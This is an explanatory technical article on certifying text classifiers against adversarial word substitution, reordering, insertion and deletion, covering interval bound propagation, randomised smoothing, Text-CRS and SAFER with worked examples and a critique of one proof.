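# Certified robustness for text models by randomised smoothing over word order and word embeddings

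## What does it mean to certify a text classifier?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or not spam, positive or negative for a film review, or one of several news topics. Companies use these programs to moderate content, filter junk mail and detect fraud. Most of them today are neural networks, which work on numbers, so the text has to be converted first. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and brings every text to the same length n by cutting off extra tokens or adding copies of a blank filler token at the end (padding). An embedding layer then replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Words with similar uses tend to have similar vectors. The rest of the network turns the n vectors into one score per label, and the classifier outputs the label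 with the highest score.

Small edits can change that answer. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, give the case of a film review containing the words "I've finally found a movie worse than". An ordinarily trained network labelled it negative. With "discovered" in place of "found", the same network labelled it positive. An adversarial text is one that somebody has altered in this way, so that the classifier gets it wrong while a human reader sees much the same meaning as before. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, sort the word-level edits into four operations:

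| Operation | "this film was sadly quite dull" becomes |
|---|---|
| Substitution | this movie was sadly quite dull |
| Reordering | sadly this film was quite dull |
| Insertion | this new film was sadly quite dull |
| Deletion | this film was sadly dull |

Attackers usually search for the edit that does most damage. The substitution attack TextFooler, for example, finds the words whose removal changes the prediction most and replaces them with close neighbours in embedding space. Cruder edits also work, and Zhang and colleagues cite an average accuracy loss of 15.4% for BERT, a widely used language model from Google, when an attacker shuffles a few consecutive words. They present Text-CRS as the first general framework with proofs against all four operations, although Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, had already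 certified LSTMs, an older type of network, against combinations of string edits.

### Surviving an attack and ruling one out

The obvious way to measure a defence is to attack it. A researcher runs an attack such as TextFooler on, say, a thousand test texts and reports the share that the model still labels correctly, called the empirical robust accuracy. Any error in this number can only overestimate the model's robustness, because an attack that fails on a text may have missed an edit that would have worked.

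Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, measured how large the error can be. They allowed up to three typos per sentence, each replacing a character with a neighbour on the keyboard, so that a computer could try every variant. The sentence "you've seen them a million times" has 2,951 variants. A model that had gone through adversarial training (training on inputs altered to make it fail) kept 74.9% accuracy against HotFlip, a standard automatic attack, but 25.8% when the researchers tried every variant. The gap was smaller with synonyms in place of typos (76.8% and 74.6%), where there are far fewer variants for the attack to miss.

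To certify a text is to prove that no permitted edit changes the answer. *S-GBT* (2026) has the condition for synonym swaps in its usual form:

f(x′) = f(x) = y for every x′ in S(x)

Here f is the classifier, x the text, y its correct label, and S(x) the set of all texts that result from replacing any of the words in x with listed synonyms. A certificate applies only to the texts in this set. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds. It may be lower than the true robust accuracy, because a proof method can fail on a text that is in fact safe. Accuracy measured under attack may be higher, so the true value lies between the two.

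A text of ordinary length has too many possible edits to try them all, so a proof has to cover them without checking each one. When Jia and colleagues allowed each word at most eight near-synonyms, the median review in IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews, had 10³¹ variants, and the maximum was 10²⁷¹.

### Following ranges through the network

Jia and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both did this in 2019 with interval bound propagation (IBP), a technique from computer vision. IBP sends a range of values through the network instead of a single value.

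Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, "good" is at (1.0, 0.2), and its permitted replacements are "fine" at (0.8, 0.5) and "nice" at (0.9, 0.1). The smallest box around the three points runs from 0.8 to 1.0 in the first coordinate and from 0.1 to 0.5 in the second. Let the next layer compute twice the first coordinate minus the second. Over the box, its output is at least 2 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.1 and at most 2 × 1.0 − 0.1 = 1.9, and the following layer receives this range as its input. If, at the end of the network, the lowest possible score of the correct label is still above the highest possible score of every other label, then no combination of swaps can change the answer.

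The range in this example is slightly too wide. The three actual words give 1.8, 1.1 and 1.7, and the 1.9 comes from a corner of the box where there is no word. The proof remains valid because the true values all lie inside the range, but each layer adds more slack, and a very wide range proves nothing. Both teams therefore trained their networks to keep the ranges narrow by adding the worst-case loss to the training objective. This worked well on small networks. The best model of Jia and colleagues was certifiably correct on 74.2% of a sample of 1,000 IMDB reviews and scored 75.0% under a strong search attack, so its true accuracy in the worst case lies between those figures. Computing the 1,000 certificates took five seconds, compared with over three hours for the attack. However, ordinary accuracy fell from 89% to 81%.

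The main weakness of interval bound propagation (IBP) is that it works poorly on deep networks. Huang and colleagues used networks with few layers and warned that the bounds would probably be looser with more. In *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), IBP gave no usable result on BERT, because the intervals grow exponentially with the number of layers.

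BERT is also a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Its self-attention layers make verification harder because they multiply together two quantities that both depend on the altered words, and because every position in the text draws on every other. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, built the first verifier for transformers by enclosing each such product between two sloping planes, which fit more closely than horizontal ones. DeepT, the method of Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, uses zonotopes, shapes that, unlike boxes, can record how several coordinates vary together. Bonaert and colleagues report certified radii 28 times larger on average than the state of the art then. However, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation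 for Transformer Verification*, say that DeepT is more efficient than the version of Shi's method that works backwards through the network, but does not verify more. The factor of 28 probably comes from a comparison with a faster variant that has looser bounds.

Sources also differ on which word operations DeepT covers. The comparison table in Text-CRS lists it as covering all four, whereas *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) lists both DeepT and Shi's verifier as covering substitutions only. The narrower reading seems right, because an inserted word moves every later word along by one position. The range at each position would then have to be wide enough to include a quite different word, and ranges that wide prove nothing.

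Work on this route continues on small models. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) still describe transformer verification as "at a very early stage", and they tested their improvement on small transformer classifiers and on TinyBERT, a cut-down BERT. A proof for a full-sized model seems to need a method that does not have to follow the arithmetic inside the network.

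### The smoothed classifier

Randomised smoothing is such a method. It treats the trained model as a black box and builds a second classifier around it, for which we can prove robustness guarantees whatever the original model computes. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the method its standard form for images, after other researchers had proved weaker guarantees for the same construction. *SAFER* (2020) then applied the idea to synonym swaps in text.

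The construction starts from an ordinary trained model, the base classifier h. Its designer picks a smoothing distribution, which is a procedure for altering a text at random, such as replacing each word with a random synonym, shuffling the words, or adding random numbers to the embeddings. Applying this procedure to a text x gives a noisy copy of x. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that h is most likely to return on a random noisy copy. This label is A, with probability pA, and the second most likely label is B, with probability pB.

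If h labels 90% of the noisy copies of a review negative and 10% positive, then g labels the review negative, with pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1. This result does not depend on how h labels the unaltered review.

The certificate covers g, not h, so anyone who wants the protection has to deploy g, which means running h on many noisy copies of each text. These copies look unlike ordinary text, but h has to classify them accurately. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base classifiers on noisy inputs, and the text methods do much the same.

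### Why a small edit cannot move the vote far

Suppose an attacker changes x into x′. The smoothed classifier then draws its noisy copies around x′ instead of x. If the noise is strong compared with the edit, the two collections of noisy copies overlap heavily, so h classifies mostly the same texts as before. Total variation distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are, as the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never produce the same outcome.

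Let t be the total variation distance between the noisy copies of x and the noisy copies of x′. "h returns A on the noisy copy" is an event, so its probability changes by at most t when x becomes x′. The same goes for every other label. After the edit, then:

- label A has probability at least pA − t;
- any other label has probability at most pB + t.

A is still ahead as long as pA − t > pB + t, in other words as long as

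pA − pB > 2t

Nothing in the argument refers to the structure of h. It could be a transformer with billions of parameters or a lookup table.

For example, suppose the noise replaces one word with a random pick from a list of ten, and the attacker swaps that word for another whose own list of ten shares eight entries with the first. Each list has two entries that the other lacks, with a total probability of 0.2, so t = 0.2. A text with pA = 0.75 and pB = 0.20 is safe from this swap because the gap of 0.55 exceeds 2t = 0.4. A text with pA = 0.65 and pB = 0.30 gets no certificate because its gap is only 0.35, though it may still be safe.

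For each kind of noise, we still need to work out how t grows with the size of the edit. The certified radius is the size up to which 2t stays below the gap. Three measures of size are common in this field. Suppose a change adds 3 to the first entry of a vector, leaves the second alone and subtracts 4 from the third. Its L0 size is the number of entries that changed, here 2. Its L1 size is the sum of the absolute changes, 7. Its L2 size is the straight-line length, √(9 + 16) = 5. For two texts of equal length, the number of positions where the words differ is an L0 measure, also known as the Hamming distance. Zhang and colleagues use L1 for substitution and reordering, L2 for insertion and L0 for deletion, so a radius of 3 for one operation is not comparable with a radius of 3 for another.

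### The sharper result for Gaussian noise

The total variation argument works for any noise, but it throws information away. Cohen and colleagues showed how much can be recovered when the noise is Gaussian, which means adding an independent, normally distributed random number with standard deviation σ to every entry of the input. In that case g's answer cannot change under any shift whose L2 size is below

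R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, Cohen's radius is 2.33σ. The total variation rule gives only 1.32σ for the same Gaussian noise and probabilities. Its radius never exceeds 1.35σ, even when pA = 1, while Cohen's grows without limit as pA approaches 1.

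The improvement comes from considering the worst case consistent with what is known about h, which is only that it returns A on a region of inputs with probability pA under the noise around x. In the worst case, this region has as little probability as possible after the attacker shifts x by some vector δ. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests that *UniCR* (2022) restates for this purpose, shows how to construct such a region. For each point, take the ratio of its likelihood after the shift to its likelihood before. The region consists of the points with the lowest ratios, added until their total probability before the shift reaches pA.

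For two Gaussians of equal spread, the ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. So the worst possible base classifier is a very simple one, with a flat boundary at right angles to the attack. After the shift it returns A with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where ‖δ‖ is the L2 size of the shift. With only two labels, A wins while this is above one half, which is the case exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(pA). That is the radius formula with pB = 1 − pA. To see the gain in numbers, take pA = 0.99 and a shift of size σ. The worst case leaves A with a probability of about 0.91. Total variation distance between the two Gaussians is about 0.38, so the cruder argument can only promise 0.61.

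Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius is tight. For any shift longer than R, there is some base classifier with the same pA and pB whose smoothed version changes its answer. Certifying a larger radius would require more information about h than those two probabilities.

Increasing σ multiplies the radius but also makes inputs harder for the base classifier to classify, so more noise does not always mean more safety. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 had an ordinary accuracy of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. With σ = 1.00, it could certify a radius of 3.0 for 12% of the images, but its ordinary accuracy fell to 44%.

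### Working from samples

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated by running h on a finite number of noisy copies and counting the outcomes. The certificate is therefore statistical, and the procedure of Cohen and colleagues accounts for the sampling error.

The procedure first draws a small batch of noisy copies, 100 in Cohen and colleagues' experiments, and takes the most frequent answer as the candidate for A. It then draws a fresh batch of 100,000 and counts how often that candidate appears. The batches must be separate because the candidate may have come top of the first one partly by luck, and reusing that batch would bias the count in its favour. From the second count the procedure computes a lower bound on pA that holds with confidence 1 − α, where α is the accepted risk of error, set to 0.001 by Cohen and colleagues. For pB it uses 1 minus the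 lower bound on pA, as if all the remaining probability belonged to one rival. This can make the certificate weaker than necessary when there are many labels, but a finer calculation with C labels would need more than C times as many samples. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) describes the simpler method as the standard routine.

If the lower bound on pA is one half or less, the procedure abstains and issues no certificate. Otherwise it puts the bound into the radius formula. If 95,000 of the 100,000 copies get answer A, the lower bound is about 0.948 and the radius is about 1.62σ, slightly less than the 1.64σ that a pA of exactly 0.95 would give.

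Sampling reduces the certified radius more when the classifier's answers are nearly unanimous. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, pA could be slightly below 1, because the sample may have missed rare exceptions. The best lower bound on pA is α^(1/n), which is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. Φ⁻¹ of that is about 3.81, so no input can get a radius above roughly 3.8σ, however stable the classifier is around it. This ceiling rises slowly with the number of samples, from 2.46σ at 1,000 to 4.35σ at a million. (Cohen and colleagues say that a radius of 4σ takes around 100,000 samples, but by their formula it takes closer to 220,000.) In a plot of certified accuracy against radius, the curve drops to zero at this ceiling because of the sample size, so we can't infer anything about the model from the drop.

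The risk α applies to each certificate separately, so one false certificate in a test set of 1,000 texts would not be surprising at α = 0.001. IBP has no such risk because it involves no sampling, and it needs much less computation where it works at all. Certifying one ImageNet picture by smoothing took 110 seconds on 2019 hardware.

Returning g's answer without a radius takes far fewer samples, so day-to-day use needs less computation. The procedure can still abstain, which it does when the leading answer is not clearly ahead of the runner-up. At α = 0.001 on ImageNet, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples each, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this with an edit just inside the certified radius. The edit may bring the vote so close to even that g's answer is still A, as proved, but the procedure can't confirm it with any practical number of samples, and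 the user gets no answer.

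## How can edits be written as changes in word order and word vectors?

The Gaussian radius compares two inputs entry by entry. This suits images, because changing one pixel leaves the others in place. But inserting a word into a text shifts all the later words, so almost every entry from that point on changes. In Text-CRS, Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by representing a text as two matrices, one for the word vectors and one for their order, and measuring changes to each separately.

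### Two matrices for one text

For example, the sentence "this film was quite dull" can be padded to n = 7 slots. Its embedding matrix w has one row per token. The first row is the vector for "this", and the last two rows are padding. Each row has 300 numbers in the LSTM version of Text-CRS and 768 in the BERT version.

The permutation matrix u records where each of these vectors goes. It has n rows and n columns. Row i contains a single 1, in the column for the slot that vector i occupies, and zeros everywhere else. In the unaltered text every vector is in its own slot, so the ones run down the diagonal. A row of u holds no more information than one slot number, so the tables here give only the number:

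| Row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector in w | this | film | was | quite | dull | pad | pad |
| Slot in u | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The classifier receives the vectors in slot order, which Zhang and colleagues write as u·w. (As an ordinary matrix product this would be uᵀw, because the rows of u stand for vectors and its columns for slots.) The classifier never receives u and w separately, so two different pairs of matrices that put the same vectors in the same slots give it the same input.

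### The four operations

Substitution changes w and leaves u alone. If an attacker replaces "film" with "movie", the second row of w becomes the vector for "movie":

| Row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector in w | this | **movie** | was | quite | dull | pad | pad |
| Slot in u | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

To measure the size of this change, Zhang and colleagues number the synonyms of each word from closest to farthest, with 0 for the word itself. If "movie" is the closest synonym of "film", the whole edit is written as the list (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Its size is the sum of the list, so swapping one word for its third-closest synonym counts as much as swapping three words for their closest ones.

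Reordering changes u and leaves w alone. Moving "was" to the front gives "was this film quite dull":

| Row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector in w | this | film | was | quite | dull | pad | pad |
| Slot in u | **2** | **3** | **1** | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The row of u for "was" has changed from (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0).

Insertion changes both matrices. Suppose the attacker inserts "new" before "film". The later vectors all move along by one slot, and the last one drops off the end to keep the length at seven. Zhang and colleagues then list the new vector in the last row of w, where the lost vector used to be, and use u to send it to slot 2:

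| Row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector in w | this | film | was | quite | dull | pad | **new** |
| Slot in u | 1 | **3** | **4** | **5** | **6** | **7** | **2** |

In slot order, this is "this new film was quite dull" followed by one padding token. The change in w is the difference between the new vector and the one it overwrote. Here the overwritten vector was padding, which in Text-CRS is a vector of zeros, so the L2 size of the change is the length of the vector for "new". If a text fills all its slots, the insertion overwrites the last word's vector and so removes that word. The size of the change is then the distance between the inserted word and the last word in embedding space, wherever the attacker inserts the new word.

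Deletion also changes both. To delete "quite", we turn its vector into padding and send that padding to the last slot, and the vectors after it move up by one:

| Row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector in w | this | film | was | **pad** | dull | pad | pad |
| Slot in u | 1 | 2 | 3 | **7** | **4** | **5** | **6** |

For deletion, Zhang and colleagues give each row of w a state, 1 if it is kept and 0 if it is deleted, and measure the size of the edit by the number of zeros. Deleting "quite" and deleting "dull" both have size 1, although only "dull" makes the review negative.

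This definition of deletion fits texts of at most n words. If the original is longer, deleting one of the words kept moves the first cut-off word into the last slot, where the definition puts padding. In terms of the two matrices, this is closer to an insertion, because one row of w now holds a word that was not there before.

An attacker can also combine operations. For example, "Was this movie quite dull" has the w of the substitution example and the u of the reordering example. Zhang and colleagues say the four operations cover almost all the changes attackers make to texts.

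### Why keep order apart from the vectors?

The two matrices do not make any new texts possible, since changing w alone is enough to produce any sequence of seven words. What the split changes is the measured size of an edit. Consider inserting "sadly" at the front, first without the split:

| Slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | this | film | was | quite | dull | pad | pad |
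| After | sadly | this | film | was | quite | dull | pad |

The attacker added only one word, but six of the seven rows changed. If u records the word order separately, only one row of w changes, from padding to "sadly", and the rest of the edit is a change in u.

To estimate the gain roughly, suppose that the vectors of any two different tokens are a distance of 1 apart. The L2 size of this insertion is then √6, or about 2.4, without the split and 1 with it. IMDB reviews in the Text-CRS experiments average 215 words. If a review of that length has enough padding and no word repeated next to itself, an insertion at the front changes 216 rows and has an L2 size of about 14.7 without the split, while the change in w is still 1.

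With 100,000 samples, Gaussian smoothing cannot certify a radius above about 3.8σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Covering a distance of 14.7 would therefore take a standard deviation of almost 4 in every entry of every vector, when the words are only 1 apart. A classifier seems unlikely to recognise the words under that much noise. For a distance of 1, a standard deviation of about 0.26 could be enough.

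Researchers had already faced this problem with images. Even a slight rotation changes nearly every pixel in a photograph, so they certified the parameters of the transformation, such as the angle, instead of the pixel differences. Zhang and colleagues cite that work as a precedent, but it covers no image transformation equivalent to insertion or deletion.

### Displacement

We still need a measure for changes to u. Zhang and colleagues take the number of positions by which each vector has moved, ignoring direction, and add these up over the whole text. If vector i moves to slot rᵢ, then

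displacement = |r₁ − 1| + |r₂ − 2| + … + |rₙ − n|

In "was this film quite dull", "this" and "film" have each moved by one position and "was" by two, so the displacement is 4.

Swapping two neighbouring words moves each by one position, for a total change of 2 positions. This is the smallest possible reordering, because a word can only move into a slot that another word leaves. Moving the first of n words to the end shifts that word by n − 1 positions and each of the other n − 1 words by one, so the total is 2(n − 1), or 12 for seven words.

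Mathematicians studied this quantity, called total displacement, long before anyone used it to certify classifiers. *The generating function for total displacement* (2014) traces the name to Donald Knuth and notes that the total is always twice the sum of the forward moves, because the forward and backward moves cover equal distances. Total displacement is therefore always even, so a certified radius of 5 covers no more reorderings than a radius of 4.

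Displacement doesn't measure how many words have moved. Swapping the first and last of seven words also gives a displacement of 12, even though the five words between them don't move. Zhang and colleagues give an example of this kind in Text-CRS, using a negative review that begins "Good Story bad heroine" and later includes "That was too much for me". The attacker swaps "bad" and "me", which makes the base classifier misclassify the review. The two words are at least seven positions apart, so the edit has a displacement of at least 14, although only two words have moved.

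The largest possible total displacement for a text of n words is n²/2, rounded down, according to *Compression in the Space of Permutations* (2014). Reversing a seven-word text gives the maximum of 24. In a completely random shuffle, each word moves by about n/3 positions on average, as *How permutations displace points and stretch intervals* (2015) shows, so the total is about n²/3. For 200 words, the total is roughly 13,300, and the maximum is 20,000.

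### What one inserted or deleted word costs

An insertion at slot j moves the new vector from slot n to slot j, a distance of n − j, and shifts n − j other vectors along by one slot each, so the total displacement is 2(n − j). A deletion at slot j makes the same moves in reverse, so its displacement is also 2(n − j). In the tables above, inserting "new" at slot 2 gives a displacement of 10, and deleting "quite" from slot 4 gives a displacement of 6.

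Edits near the front therefore cause large displacements. In a text of 200 slots, inserting one word at the beginning has a displacement of 398, as much as 199 separate swaps of neighbours. This is only about 3% of the displacement from a full shuffle, but it is large compared with what Text-CRS can certify. Its radius for reordering cannot exceed the size of the groups within which it shuffles the words, and a group has at most n words. Any insertion or deletion in the first half of the slots exceeds that limit. Separating order from the word vectors keeps the change in w small, but it moves the rest of the edit into u, which the certificate must still cover.

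Some of this displacement comes from how Text-CRS defines the operations. Padding vectors are all identical, so after deleting "quite" we could put the new padding in slot 5, directly after "dull", and leave the other two padding vectors where they were. The classifier would receive exactly the same input, but the displacement would be 2 instead of 6. A certificate for a displacement of 2 therefore covers the order change in this deletion. With m real words in the text, the smallest displacement that describes a deletion at slot j is 2(m − j), and for an insertion with padding to spare it is 2(m + 1 − j). For a short text with a lot of padding, these values are much smaller than those given by the Text-CRS definitions. There is no reduction for an insertion at the front of a text that fills its slots.

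Edit distance does not have this problem, because one inserted or deleted word counts as 1 wherever it is. *CERT-ED* (2024) certifies edit distance directly, by deleting tokens at random and keeping the rest in order.

### A noise for each operation

Text-CRS uses a different smoothing distribution for each operation, chosen to resemble what the attacker does:

| Operation | Matrices changed | Noise | Measure of the radius |
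|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | w | Staircase: replaces words with random synonyms, close ones more often than distant ones | L1: sum of the synonym numbers |
| Reordering | u | Uniform: shuffles words at random within groups | L1: displacement |
| Insertion | u and w | Gaussian: adds Gaussian noise to w; also shuffles the whole text | L2: distance between the new vectors and those they overwrite; displacement for u |
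| Deletion | u and w | Bernoulli: turns each word into padding with a fixed probability p; also shuffles the whole text | L0: number of words deleted; displacement for u |

The staircase distribution is named for its shape, with the probability falling in steps from one synonym to the next. A Bernoulli variable has only two outcomes, here "keep" and "delete".

In the theorems of Zhang and colleagues, insertion and deletion each have two radii, and an edit is safe if its change to w is below one radius and its displacement is below the other. Taken literally, the second condition would exclude most edits near the front, but a full shuffle makes it unnecessary. If the noise puts all n vectors into a completely random order, the noisy copies have the same distribution whatever the original order was, so a change to u alone doesn't affect the vote, and only the change to w has to be certified.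 The drawback is that the base classifier has to work without information about word order, and the smoothed classifier always gives "this film was quite dull" and "was this film quite dull" the same label.

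## How does smoothing certify against word substitution?

Smoothing methods for word substitution differ mainly in what they assume about the attacker's replacements. SAFER assumes that the attacker picks them from a synonym list that the defender also has. Text-CRS assumes this too, and adds a ranking of each list. RanMASK, a 2023 method, needs no list, but its certificate covers only a few changed words per text.

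### Overlapping lists

SAFER, by Ye, Gong and Liu, gives each word a synonym list, which holds the words an attacker may substitute for it, and a noise list, which holds the word itself and the other words the defender may substitute for it. To make a noisy copy of a text, the defender replaces every word with one drawn uniformly at random from its noise list.

Suppose the attacker swaps a word for one of its synonyms. The synonym has a noise list of its own, and the overlap q is the share of entries that the two noise lists have in common. If both lists have 100 entries and 90 of them are the same, q is 0.9. A noisy copy of the original text could also have come from the altered text only if the random pick at every changed position is one of the shared entries. The picks are independent, so the probability of this is the product of the overlaps. The total variation distance between the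 two collections of noisy copies is therefore

t = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_R

where R is the number of changed words. With two changed words and an overlap of 0.9 for each, t = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. The smoothed answer is safe as long as pA − pB > 2t, so the gap has to exceed 0.38.

The defender does not know which words the attacker will change, or into what. For each word, Ye and colleagues therefore use the synonym whose noise list overlaps least with that word's own. They then multiply the R lowest overlaps in the text, where R is the most words the attacker may change. The result covers every permitted combination of swaps.

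The total variation rule loses none of the available radius here, although it lost much of it for Gaussian noise. With equal chances and noise lists of equal length, any noisy copy that both texts can produce is equally likely to come from either, so a sharper rule would have no further differences in probability to use. Ye and colleagues prove that the bound is tight, meaning that for given values of pA and pB, some base classifier loses as much of its vote as the bound allows.

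The certificate's coverage depends on how the defender builds the noise lists. Ye and colleagues treat two words as synonyms if their embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. (Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and its maximum is 1.) They then group words that are connected by a chain of synonyms. A word's noise list is its whole group if the group has fewer than 100 words, and otherwise the 100 members closest to it.

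Inside a small group all the overlaps are 1, so the attacker gains nothing from a swap, because the noise is the same whichever member of the group is in the text. In large groups the product of the overlaps falls quickly as more words change. Six changed words with an overlap of 0.9 each give a product of 0.53. A seventh lowers it to 0.48, at which point 2t is above 1 and no text can be certified. In their experiments, Ye and colleagues let the attacker change every word in the text. For an IMDB review of average length, 215 words, the overlaps would then have to average more than 0.996. The reviews that were certified must have consisted almost entirely of words without synonyms and words from small groups.

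The limit of 100 words is a compromise. Ye and colleagues tried several limits on IMDB with a convolutional network, a fairly small type of model that processes text in short windows:

| Maximum length of noise list | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

Longer lists overlap more, so the certificate covers nearly every text that the smoothed classifier gets right. But they also include words only distantly related to the original, so the base classifier makes more mistakes.

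On the same kind of network, the two methods based on interval bound propagation reached 79.7% and 78.7%, slightly less than SAFER. The difference was larger on Amazon product reviews with five possible ratings, where SAFER certified 24.9% and the other two 14.0% and 12.4%. More importantly, SAFER also worked on BERT, reaching a certified accuracy of 87.4% on IMDB. An ordinary BERT model got 91% of unaltered reviews right but only 20.1% under the TextFooler attack.

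Each of these certificates uses 5,000 noisy copies of the text and has a 1% risk of being wrong, ten times the risk that Cohen and colleagues accepted. To allow for sampling error, Ye and colleagues require the measured gap to exceed 2t by a margin, which is 0.046 for two labels. In the example with two changed words, the measured gap must therefore be about 0.43 instead of 0.38.

### A ranking instead of equal chances

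Zhang and colleagues object that giving every synonym an equal chance is unrealistic, because "excellent" is closer in meaning to "good" than "admirable" is, and so is a more likely substitute. I don't think this undermines SAFER's proof, which holds whichever synonym the attacker chooses.

The defender chooses the noise, which doesn't have to resemble the attack. But close synonyms are a practical choice because they keep the noisy copies nearer to the original meaning, which should make the copies easier to classify.

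Text-CRS ranks each word's synonyms by cosine similarity and multiplies the probability of drawing a synonym by e^(−ε) at each step down the list. Zhang and colleagues set ε to 5/s, where s is the length of the list, and tried lengths of 50, 100 and 250. With s = 100, ε is 0.05, so each synonym is about 5% less likely than the one before it, and the hundredth is about 1/148 as likely as the word itself. The noise is still heavy, because a word with a full list of 100 synonyms stays unchanged in only about 5% of the noisy copies.

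Let D be the size of the attack in rank steps. In the proof, one step changes the probability of any particular noisy copy by a factor of at most e^ε, so D steps change it by at most e^(εD). The same limit applies to any collection of noisy copies, including all those that the base classifier labels A. After the attack, then:

- label A has probability at least pA × e^(−εD);
- any other label has probability at most pB × e^(εD).

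A stays ahead as long as D is below (1/2ε) log(pA/pB), where log is the natural logarithm.

We can also start from the noisy copies that do not get label A. Their probability, 1 − pA, grows to at most (1 − pA) × e^(εD), and A keeps the rest. Comparing this with the upper limit for the other labels gives a second bound on D, which is −(1/ε) log(1 − pA + pB). Both bounds are valid, so the theorem takes the larger one:

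radius = max{ (1/2ε) log(pA/pB), −(1/ε) log(1 − pA + pB) }

If pB equals 1 − pA, the second expression is always at least as large as the first. Text-CRS follows Cohen's sampling routine, which sets pB this way, so the first expression would matter only to a defender who estimates pB separately.

For example, if ε = 0.05, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the first expression gives 46 and the second gives 78, so the radius is 78 rank steps. An attacker could swap 78 words for their closest synonyms, 26 words for their third-closest, or one word for the 78th on its list. AG News items average 43 words, so in a typical item the attacker could swap every word for its closest synonym with 35 steps left. In an average IMDB review, 78 such swaps would cover only about a third of the words.

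As with Gaussian noise, the number of samples limits the radius. With 100,000 noisy copies and a 0.1% risk of error, the largest possible values are:

| List length s | ε | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 89 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 178 |
| 250 | 0.02 | 444 |

Zhang and colleagues illustrate their results with a radius of 200 on a 50-word sentence, where the attacker can replace each word with any of its four closest synonyms. Only the longest list can give a radius that large, and doing so requires a pA of about 0.991.

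### Does the substitute have the same list?

The factor of e^ε per step depends on the noise keeping the same shape and only shifting position when the attacker substitutes a synonym. In the proof, the synonyms of the original word lie along one numbered line, and the noise for the original text is centred on position 0. If the attacker uses the fourth synonym, the noise for the altered text is centred on position 4 of the same line.

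A deployed classifier receives only the altered text. If that text contains "admirable", the defender ranks the synonyms of "admirable", because nothing shows that the word used to be "good". Zhang and colleagues describe just such a separate ranking for each target word. The noise around "admirable" is then not a shifted copy of the noise around "good", and the theorem doesn't apply as it stands. (This objection comes from comparing the proof with the description of the method. It is not a published critique, and it doesn't rest on a certificate that failed in practice.)

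Some invented ranks show what can go wrong. Suppose that "excellent" is the closest synonym of "good", so the swap counts as one step:

| Word drawn by the noise | Rank on the list of "good" | Distance from "excellent" in the proof | Rank on the list of "excellent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| excellent | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| superb | 30 | 29 | 1 |

With ε = 0.05, the proof allows the probability of "superb" to rise by a factor of at most e^0.05, or about 1.05. It actually rises by a factor of e^1.45, or about 4.3, because the swap moves "superb" up 29 ranks and so has the effect of 29 steps for this word.

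The problem is worse if the lists contain different words. Suppose the noise for "admirable" has a 60% chance of producing a word that is not on the list for "good", and the base classifier mislabels every noisy copy with such a word in that position. Noisy copies of the original text never have one there, so pA can still be 0.99 and the radius 78. Swapping "good" for "admirable" counts as four steps, which is inside the radius, but it leaves label A with at most 40% of the vote. With two labels, this changes the smoothed answer, so the certificate is false.

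How often this could happen depends on the lists. Zhang and colleagues say they use the same synonym sets as SAFER. If these include SAFER's groups, all the words in a small group have the same entries on their lists, though in different orders. In a group of ten words, no entry can move by more than nine ranks, so a radius of 78 would still guarantee robustness to any eight swaps. This is much weaker than a guarantee against 78 swaps for the closest synonym. There is no such limit in large groups, where the lists have different entries.

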